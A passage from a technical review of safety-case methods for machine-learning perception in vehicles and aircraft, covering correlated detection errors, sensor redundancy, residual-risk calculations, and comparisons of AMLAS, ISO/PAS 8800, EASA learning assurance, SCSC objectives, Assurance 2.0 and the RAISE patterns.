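Misses can also come in runs, for instance while a pedestrian walks through a shadow. Suppose the chance of a miss is 80% after a miss and 5% after a detection. The detector still finds pedestrians in 80% of frames, but each run of misses lasts five frames on average. A majority vote over five frames then fails about 18% of the time, barely better than the 20% for a single frame. Waiting longer does help here, because the pedestrian eventually leaves the shadow, but at 10 frames per second and 50 km/h, the car gets about 7 metres closer during an average run.

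In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues argue that a long gap in detection may matter more than the average error. They built a simulation in which engineers can separately change the average detection rate and the length of the gaps, then watch how the car drives. A team could use the same approach to find the longest gap its own car can tolerate.

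Some evidence suggests that real detectors make scattered errors. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), they often lose an object from one frame to the next even when it has hardly moved and a tracker can still follow that patch of the image. They may also find an object in only one of two nearly identical images from a stereo camera. Voting should work well for such errors. But errors can also cluster. When SMIRK ran with its anomaly detector switched on, well over four-fifths of its close-range misses involved the road worker, one of only three people in the verification data.

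A team that relies on voting should therefore state that it assumes independent errors, and test that assumption. The simplest test is to apply the vote to recorded approaches and count how many people it misses, a count that includes the effect of any clustering. The sample size is then the number of people. If 300 different pedestrians each appear in 21 frames and the vote detects them all, the team has 300 successes rather than 6,300. By the 3/n rule, it can claim only that the vote misses fewer than about 1% of such people.

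### Adding a second sensor

A radar may find a pedestrian the detector never finds, but it can't fully replace a camera. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) calls this incomplete redundancy, a term it takes from Cassel and colleagues, meaning that each sensor preserves only part of the information the car needs. Radar might show that something is 30 metres ahead without showing whether it is a child or a bin.

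*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes an independent second perception path, possibly one that doesn't use AI, to help with problems such as telling a real car from a picture of one on a billboard. But even two very different methods can fail in the same situation.

Suppose the detector and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose that 5% of encounters take place in difficult scenes, where each sensor misses 15% of pedestrians, but that each still misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of scene, both sensors now miss the same pedestrian about once in 900 encounters, roughly eleven times as often.

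*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that sensor performance depends strongly on the scenario, so the scenario can be a common cause of errors. A stationary object, for example, may be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one. The framework estimates the sensors' performance separately for each scenario. This requires a lot of data, and records from cars already on the road may not be enough because those cars usually carry older sensors. The developers also need a fleet with the new sensors, and tests on a track for dangerous situations the fleet rarely meets.

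Assuming that the sensors err independently greatly reduces the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, a team needs about 30,000 encounters without a double miss to show directly that double misses happen less than once in 10,000. If the sensors are independent, it needs only about 300 encounters without a miss for each. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses splitting the validation in this way and says that engineers must either verify the independence or allow for dependence in their statistics. A beta-binomial model allows for dependence by letting the chance of an error vary between situations, so that errors tend to occur together. This is more realistic, but the team still needs data from both sensors in the same scenes to estimate how much the chance varies.

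### Slower driving and human help

AMLAS also allows "safe degraded operation", in which the system does less but stays safe. On a wet road, the example car needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, which leaves the detector 13 frames to find a pedestrian visible from 50 metres. At 30 km/h, the car needs only about 13 metres to stop, and the detector has 44 frames. Slowing down also reduces the harm if the car hits someone. The measure is attractive because the car only has to detect that conditions are poor, not identify which detection is wrong.

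However, the car has to slow down before the pedestrian appears, and a car that slows for every light shower would annoy its driver, who might switch the system off.

A human can be the final safeguard, but the detector gives no warning when it misses a pedestrian, so the driver can correct the error only by watching the road as carefully as if the detector weren't there.

The safety assessment that Pai uses for the aircraft sign detector relies on people in this way. Pilots are expected to look out for "No Entry" signs themselves, and the system is extra protection in case they are distracted. Losing the alert therefore counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance permits a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. If pilots started to rely on the alert and looked out less, that classification would no longer be justified, and the detector would need to meet a stricter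 target. Hospitals face the same problem with pathologists who check an AI system's biopsy results.

### A rough sum of the remaining risk

The residual gap is the part of the step from "the model meets its requirement" to "the hazard is under control" that the evidence doesn't cover. A simple sum can show where some of the risk might come from. For one encounter with a pedestrian, the chance of harm is:

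(1 − a)·e·t + a·m·f + a·(1 − m)·r

- *a* is the chance that a deployment assumption is false, for example because it is dark.
- *e* is the chance that the model makes an error while the assumptions hold.
- *t* is the chance that the rest of the car fails to tolerate that error.
- *m* is the chance that the car doesn't notice the false assumption.
- *f* is the chance of harm if it doesn't notice.
- *r* is the chance that the car notices but its response fails and harm follows.

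The next table uses invented values: *a* = 0.01, *e* = 0.001, *t* = 0.1, *m* = 0.1, *f* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.01.

| Route to harm | Calculation | Chance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model errs and the car doesn't tolerate it | 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.000099 | 14% |
| An assumption fails unnoticed | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.0005 | 73% |
| The car notices but responds badly | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.00009 | 13% |
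| Total | | 0.00069 | |

That is one harmful encounter in about 1,450, which would be intolerable for a real car. A perfect model (*e* = 0) would remove only 14% of the risk, while halving the chance that a false assumption goes unnoticed would remove about 36%.

This result depends on the chosen values. If assumptions fail in one encounter in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the model's errors account for 63% of the risk, and a better detector becomes the obvious priority. The calculation can help a team decide which quantity to measure next, but it doesn't establish how safe the car is.

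The value of *m* also depends on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Suppose the team's monitors detect every violation of an assumption in its log, but one violation in ten concerns an assumption that isn't there. Then *m* is 0.1, and improving the existing monitors wouldn't reduce it. To reduce it, the team would have to find the missing assumptions.

The sum also treats a correct detection as safe, although the decision module may still respond wrongly or the brakes may fail. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models such failures and finds that, when perception failures are rare, the risk of an accident depends almost entirely on how often the car makes a bad decision after detecting a hazard correctly and on time. The study varied this rate between one in a million and one in 100,000. Changes to the other parameters had a negligible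 effect, so better detection would have done little to reduce the risk.

The sum also omits harm from unnecessary braking and hazards that the team never identified. Engineers could add a term for the braking, but they can't calculate one for the unknown hazards, and a guess might give the impression that somebody had assessed them.

### Deriving a target and measuring the model against it

In a real safety case, engineers need a way to replace the invented values. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a chain of methods that runs from the hazards of the whole system down to tests on the model.

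Engineers begin with a hazard and operability study, then link each cause to its consequences in a chain of events. These chains become branches of a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to a system failure. The engineers set an acceptable probability for the system failure at the top of the tree, then work down to find how often each component may fail.

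Suppose the braking car must stop in all but 10 of every million encounters with a pedestrian. It fails to stop if the brakes fail, which happens once in a million encounters, or if the detector and the radar both miss the pedestrian. Both sensors may therefore miss the pedestrian in at most 9 of every million encounters. If the radar misses one pedestrian in 100, the detector may miss at most 9 in 10,000. This calculation multiplies the two miss rates, so it is valid only if the sensors fail independently.

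Next, Dong and colleagues estimate how often the model really fails. Their measure is the probability that it misclassifies the next random input it meets in use. This depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. If 90% of images show daylight with an error rate of 0.1%, 9% show dusk with 2%, and 1% show fog with 20%, the overall error rate is 0.47%. A plain average of the three rates would be over 7%. Their method does the same with much smaller groups:

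1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from collected data how likely each cell is to occur in use.
3. Try random inputs from each cell and record the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its likelihood and add up the results.

Images have far too many cells for this, so the team compresses the images with another network, estimates the likelihoods in the compressed form, and tests only a sample of cells. The table compares the estimates with the ordinary error rate on test data. The team trained the "hardened" models on images altered to fool them.

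| Model | Ordinary test error | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, hardened | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Colour photographs | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Colour photographs, hardened | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For photographs, the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. The hardened model makes nearly twice as many mistakes on ordinary images, but far fewer when the team adds small random changes. Which model is safer depends on how closely those changes resemble what a real camera produces. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, and say that a safety case would have to justify this assumption.

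The low estimates are suspect. For the points on a square, the estimated error is about a quarter of the test error, even though the method assumes that the collected data represent real use. One possible reason is that when a cell contains no collected data, the method treats the model's most common answer there as correct. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no error. For a pedestrian detector, the empty cells might be the ones with wheelchair users. Dong and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest asking people to label those cells.

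There is also a problem with the published confidence bounds. For the points, the paper gives an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%, but its formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88% for that variance. The published bound is right only if the figure in the variance column is actually a standard deviation. A team using the method should recalculate the bounds.

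The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. The hazard study found that misclassifying an object could lead to erratic navigation or a collision. One proposed safeguard is a degraded mode in which the vehicle keeps its greatest safe distance from an object when the object's classification is uncertain. The team built part of the fault tree and estimated the model's reliability, but did not set a numerical target for the vehicle. They wanted to base the target on the performance of human divers and remote operators but couldn't find enough data.

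So the study demonstrates each part of the chain but doesn't show that the vehicle is safe enough. It also covers only classification. A detector must also find the object in time and locate it correctly, and a tracker must follow it. Dong and colleagues leave the arguments for detection and tracking to future work.

The team also tried the method on a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Hardening its detector lowered mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. They conclude that hardening can make a model less reliable if the model loses too much ordinary accuracy. In another study, they applied the method to a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The estimate agreed with one based on 100,000 random samples, which helps check the calculation but not whether the samples resemble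 real patients.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Several of these calculations go wrong because two things that seem separate share a cause. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend building causal models of the system and its environment. They think these models would allow more rigorous claims that the safety requirements are complete and consistent, and would also help with testing. They also analyse why safety arguments for autonomous systems are uncertain, and look for additions to conventional methods that could bring assurance closer to the level achieved for other safety-critical systems.

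For the braking car, a causal model might show that low sun dazzles both the camera and the driver. An engineer who had counted the driver as an independent safeguard would see that the two can fail together, and could check this by comparing drivers' reactions with the detector's misses at sunset. The model can still omit a cause nobody thought of, but unlike a list of hazards, it makes predictions, and a wrong prediction can reveal that something is missing.

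Burton and colleagues don't expect to remove all uncertainty, because the environment and the systems are too complex. They therefore want assurance to be iterative and "reflective", so that everyone can see how strong the safety claims are.

A safety case is supposed to expose uncertainty, so gaps in an AMLAS argument do not prove that the method has failed. Hawkins and colleagues say that their patterns explicitly highlight assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a safety case an "epistemic discipline", meaning a way of keeping claims tied to evidence when much is unknown.

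The reply is good but incomplete. Engineers who write "we assume that misses are independent" make it easier for a reviewer to object. But a safety case protects nobody if the reviewer objects and the company sells the car anyway. The patterns also don't require a team to state how large an uncertainty is.

### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Some engineers would address this with probabilities. Dong and colleagues argue that machine learning's uncertain behaviour makes probabilistic claims necessary. Civil aviation has traditionally avoided numerical failure limits for software. Pai explains that its guidelines deliberately set them only for hardware, and require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more serious.

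Treating software differently from hardware is sensible because a worn part can fail at random, whereas a program with a mistake gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same input. A trained network that has stopped learning behaves like the program. Pai nevertheless defines a failure probability for it, based on how often the inputs it gets wrong occur in use. He expects regulators to require both numerical limits and a rigorous process for machine learning.

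This definition is reasonable, but the failure probability depends on both the network and its surroundings. A detector that fails on wheelchair users has a higher failure probability outside a hospital than on a motorway, even though the network is the same.

The probability that the detector fails is also different from the probability that the safety argument is right. Suppose an argument needs ten premises and the team is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the team should be only about 60% confident that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This calculation is a useful warning to a manager who thinks each premise looks nearly certain. However, nobody can measure a 95% chance that the assumptions log is complete, and premises that rest on the same team's judgement are unlikely to be independent. Readers could mistake a precise final figure for a measurement when every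 number behind it was a guess.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that testing alone can't provide the very high confidence needed for very demanding targets, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how the critical components work. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. This favours designs in which a simpler part that engineers do understand, such as a radar with conventional software, can prevent harm when the network is wrong.

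Numbers are most useful for things the team can count, such as how many people a five-frame vote misses or how often the camera and the radar fail together. For a premise like the log being complete, a reviewer learns more from how the team searched for missing entries than from a number.

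## How other standards and safety-case patterns take the same step

Other methods also have to get from a tested model to a safe system. We can compare them by what engineers test after integrating the model, how they record and pass on their assumptions, and who must show that the hazard is under control. Under AMLAS 2025, engineers test the component in its new setting and log their assumptions, and the people responsible for the whole system must show that the hazard is under control.

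### Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a broken camera cable, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses people in wheelchairs.

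According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a lifecycle for AI safety. Engineers identify the hazards specific to the AI's behaviour, define the boundaries and interfaces of the AI components, and check the quality and coverage of the data. Once the car is on the road, they monitor the AI and use what they learn to improve it.

The lifecycle extends the V-model of ISO 26262. Engineers break the vehicle's requirements into requirements for subsystems and components on the way down the V, then test each level against its requirements on the way up, much as in SACE.

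A precise interface definition is a good place to record assumptions such as the camera's frame rate, image size and colour order. Recording these would probably expose the colour-order fault described earlier. But the assumption that the driver is paying attention doesn't belong to any interface of the detector, so the team would have to record it elsewhere.

The carmaker has to use several standards at once to show that the hazard is under control. Failing to detect a wheelchair user falls under both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, so two teams could each assume that the other is dealing with it. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification, combines the standards for cars that drive themselves at least some of the time. The example car always has a human driver, so its maker would have to combine the standards itself.

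### Aviation: a W instead of a V

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its approach in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers "learning assurance", the agency's term for showing that a team has trained and tested a model rigorously enough.

Learning assurance diagrams are W-shaped. In the first V, engineers derive requirements, prepare data, train a model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model into the "inference model" that will run on the aircraft, verify this version, integrate it, and check the requirements again.

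For the "No Entry" sign detector that Pai analysed, the team would first show on a development computer that the network meets its limit on missed signs. They would then convert the network for the cockpit computer and repeat the measurement there. Finally, they would connect it to the rule that combines detections from several images and test whether pilots get the warning in time.

The change of hardware is hard to overlook because half of the W-shaped diagram comes after it. Engineers also describe the operating conditions twice, once for the whole system and once in more detail for the machine-learning part. A mismatch between the two descriptions can reveal a false assumption. For example, the aircraft may be cleared to taxi at night while the detector's description covers only daylight.

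The company that wants approval has to show that the hazard is under control, and the regulator has to agree. AMLAS, by contrast, does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a sale.

How much the model has to prove depends on what people do. EASA distinguishes four levels:

- At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions.
- At Level 1, it assists people.
- At Level 2, it can decide and act under human oversight.
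- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The sign detector is at Level 1, where an attentive pilot can still see a sign it misses. At Level 3, the rest of the system would have to compensate for the miss.

EASA's rules are unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposed regulations in November 2025, for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules).

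The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also still a draft. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics, is preparing it jointly with the engineering society SAE International. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (August 2025) invited comments on a "process standard" for products that use AI. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026 and a more modest title that refers to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning. A report on supporting information and another on the gaps for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

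A network that has stopped learning gives nearly the same output each time it processes the same image, so engineers can replay a failure from a test flight on the ground if the aircraft recorded the images. The same web page is therefore misleading about such networks when it describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", unlike other avionics software.

### Objectives at three levels

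The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* provides a list of objectives instead of an argument. The latest version, V4 (2024), has the same stated aims as version 3 (2022). The objective numbers below are from version 3.

The club divides an autonomous system into three levels. The "computation" is the model with the software and hardware that run it, and its objectives are mostly about preventing faults. The "autonomy architecture" connects the computation to the rest of the system and has to tolerate the faults that remain. The "platform" is the whole car, and its objectives define what the car should and shouldn't do.

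Integration mostly falls under the architecture level. The club reasons that even the best machine learning probably makes errors far more often than conventional safety-critical software, so the architecture must tolerate wrong outputs. The table lists the five objectives on tolerance, one of the club's suggestions for each, and a difficulty that would arise in the braking car.

| Objective | The system tolerates | Suggestion | Difficulty for the braking car |
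|---|---|---|---|
| ARC1-1 | Failed sensors | Use the last good input | The pedestrian may have stepped out since the last good image |
| ARC1-2 | Inputs unlike the training data | Check that each value is within the range seen in training | Almost any photograph passes, because its pixel values fall within the usual range |
| ARC1-3 | Faults inside the computation | Repeat a calculation whose result suggests a hardware error | A permanent fault gives the same wrong answer again |
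| ARC1-4 | Attacks | Get data and pre-trained networks from trusted sources | An attacker can still put a misleading pattern on a road sign |
| ARC1-5 | Wrong outputs | Switch to simple conventional software that is always safe | With a lorry close behind, neither braking nor carrying on may be safe |

These are examples rather than requirements, and the club points out several weaknesses in them. The range check works better when the input is a few measurements than when it is an image, but it can still leave gaps. If a team trained a model only on hot, bright days and cold, dark ones, a hot, dark evening would pass the check even though the team had no data for it.

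Of the suggestions, switching to conventional software helps a safety case most. If the conventional software and the switching mechanism can keep the car safe, much of the argument can rest on them, and the network needs less assurance. The approach suits a route planner better than a detector, because simple software can check a planned path against known obstacles.

After integration, engineers verify the behaviour of the whole platform (PLT1-5), starting with simulation and controlled settings such as closed roads. They also define acceptably safe behaviour (PLT1-2), show that the platform stays safe despite faults and foreseeable misuse (PLT1-4), and monitor it for new hazards (PLT1-6). Objective PLT1-1, which has no counterpart in AMLAS Stage 6, requires the team to justify using machine learning at all, because the club thinks there is a strong safety argument for using conventional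 techniques wherever possible.

The club asks for clear links from each computation, through the architecture, to the platform's behaviour, rather than a single log of assumptions. Evidence can then support claims about the platform, and the platform's limits can inform work on the model. In the braking car, a link could connect the detector's daylight limit to the light sensor and then to the rule for warning the driver. Anyone replacing the light sensor could follow the link to the detector's limit.

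The Safety-Critical Systems Club also compared its objectives with AMLAS 2021. It matched the integration work in Stage 6 to its architecture objectives and the claims about operation to its platform objectives, and concluded that its document covered the topics in AMLAS. The revised Stage 6 would need a different match, because the 2025 claim about hardware and software belongs mainly at the computation level. The club had already found a related gap in York's wider body of knowledge on autonomous systems, which had no counterpart to the club's four objectives on software and hardware.

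The club's objectives form a list, which is easy to combine with other methods, and the University of York recommends them to readers of SACE. But a team could produce evidence for every objective without arguing that the evidence as a whole shows the car is safe. The club leaves the form of that argument to the team. It also says the objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and aren't yet "proven through use".

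### A driving safety case built on Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, encourages engineers to challenge their own safety case by recording "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. They then refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. For J6.1, the AMLAS 2021 justification that the operating scenarios are sufficient, a defeater might be that no scenario includes a wheelchair user.

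*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and the company Wayve, applies the method to Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. The researchers replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a "side claim" that those requirements are complete and correct. AMLAS assumes this about the requirements it receives (A1.1), but here the team has to support it.

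The researchers then divide the argument in three steps:

1. They separate requirements, testing, and the period after release.
2. They divide these phases into 5, 6 and 4 stages, for a total of 15.
3. For each stage, they consider people, tools, materials (such as data and documents), methods and the organisation. Each of these five gets one argument that it is suitable and another that the evidence for it is good enough.

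The result is 15 × 5 × 2 = 150 smaller arguments, which the researchers organise in 15 worksheets.

They published three of the worksheets, on the requirements documents, the people who do the testing, and the methods used after release. The evidence consists of items such as the test manager's CV, a report on whether that person is qualified, and audits of documented procedures. None of the three contains a test of the car or traces a hazard to the measures that control it. A company could have qualified testers and procedures that pass every audit and still sell a car that doesn't stop for wheelchair users. The worksheets also have no column for defeaters, one of the main attractions of Assurance 2.0.

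The framework does better on the period after release, covering monitoring, incidents, changes and updates. After a change, engineers assess its effect on safety, test the car again and revise the safety case. This is more specific than the through-life process in claim G6.4 of AMLAS 2025. However, an audit can show that a monitoring method is documented without showing that it detects anything.

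The researchers also object that AMLAS calls for new kinds of evidence, such as assessments of data quality and robustness, that are complex and expensive to produce. This is true, but a framework with 150 smaller arguments may not be any cheaper. Their complaint about software support applies to their own framework too, since their tool for drawing the safety case is still future work. They criticise Dong and colleagues' patterns for not being fully connected to a safety case for the whole system. The three published worksheets have the opposite problem, because they start from the whole vehicle but never reach the network's behaviour.

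Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote an earlier set of templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, including one for a system with a separate safety monitor. The Warwick and Wayve researchers find such templates hard to scale and want a more systematic way to divide the argument. But a monitor gives engineers something outside the network that can control a hazard, which matters greatly when one network does all the driving.

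### When the model is almost the whole system

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions. For example, a passenger might tell the car to overtake the van ahead, and the model would set the steering and acceleration. It can also generate text explaining its actions.

AMLAS relies on a division between the component and the system, which lets a tracker or radar make up for some of the detector's errors. If one model turns images and instructions directly into driving actions, very little remains between the component and the hazard. This affects several stages of AMLAS:

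- In Stage 1, the requirement on the component is almost the same as the requirement on the car, such as "stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing".
- In Stage 2, there may be no boxes to measure. The team could count collisions per thousand simulated crossings, but that is already a test of the system.
- In Stage 5, tests on stored images provide weaker evidence, as Ul Haq and colleagues found for steering networks.
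- In Stage 6, the parts left to integrate are mainly the brakes, steering and tyres, and none of them can notice a missed pedestrian.

Wayve's single network raises the same difficulty, even without instructions from passengers.

Engineers can restore some of the division by adding a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as a conventional radar emergency brake. Suppose the model drives at a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and the brake prevents 99% of the resulting collisions. The car then hits someone about once in a million encounters. Engineers can give the brake its own requirement and test it separately, but they need to measure the 99% in the situations where the model fails, because those may also be the hardest for the radar.

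In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) start from a different problem. Passengers can give dangerous instructions, such as telling the car to reverse when a child is behind it. Yu and colleagues argue that existing methods for driving safety cases don't address such hazards, and propose a new one called RAISE.

Engineers begin with a conventional hazard analysis. They list what the system is supposed to do and consider how each function could fail during nine manoeuvres, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They rate how severe, likely and controllable each hazard is. Yu and colleagues add a list of "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. Engineers then fill in two argument patterns in GSN, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other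 that it accepts safe ones. Finally, they look for evidence for the lowest-level claims.

The two patterns are useful together, because a car that rejected every instruction would fully satisfy the first. But refusing an instruction can also be dangerous. If a passenger sees a pedestrian whom the model has failed to detect and shouts "stop", the car has to obey. Yu and colleagues don't give safe events a risk rating, so a team using RAISE could treat this failure as an inconvenience. The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives a real example, in which people died when an aircraft ran off the runway because its software had blocked the thrust reversers even though it was already on the ground.

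Another weakness is that the model has to detect danger before it can reject a dangerous instruction. If it doesn't detect the child behind the car, "reverse" looks like a safe instruction. In their example, Yu and colleagues set separate goals for processing the camera images correctly and rejecting dangerous instructions, but the second goal depends heavily on the first. A stronger argument would include a check that doesn't use the same network, such as a parking sensor that blocks reversing when something is behind the car.

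So far, Yu and colleagues have applied RAISE to one system, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator. They published part of its safety case and reported no new driving tests. The example therefore shows how to lay out the argument, but not whether SimLingo reliably rejects dangerous instructions. Yu and colleagues plan to try RAISE on other systems and add patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions.

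By the 3/n rule, a team would need to test the car on about 3,000 dangerous instructions, all correctly rejected, to show that it accepts fewer than one in 1,000. Showing this separately for each of the nine manoeuvres would take about 27,000 instructions. They would also have to resemble what passengers actually say, including slang, half-finished sentences and two people talking at once.

### The answers compared

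| Method | What engineers test after integration | How they record and pass on assumptions | Who shows that the hazard is under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Each level up to the whole vehicle, following the V-model | Boundaries and interfaces of the AI components | The carmaker, with the help of other ISO standards |
| EASA's learning assurance (ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft) | The converted model, then the system that contains it | Operating conditions for the system and for its machine-learning part | The company seeking approval, subject to the regulator's agreement |
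| Safety-Critical Systems Club objectives | The whole platform, starting with simulation and controlled settings | Links between the computation, architecture and platform, with no single log | The team responsible for the platform, in an argument of its own design |
| Assurance 2.0 driving case | The vehicle against its requirements, though the published worksheets contain no test results | Side claims and, in principle, defeaters | The vehicle's developer, who must also show that the requirements are complete and correct |
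| RAISE for VLA models | No new tests in the published example | Context attached to the claims, such as the use of the CARLA simulator | The driving system's developer, with patterns only for hazards from instructions |
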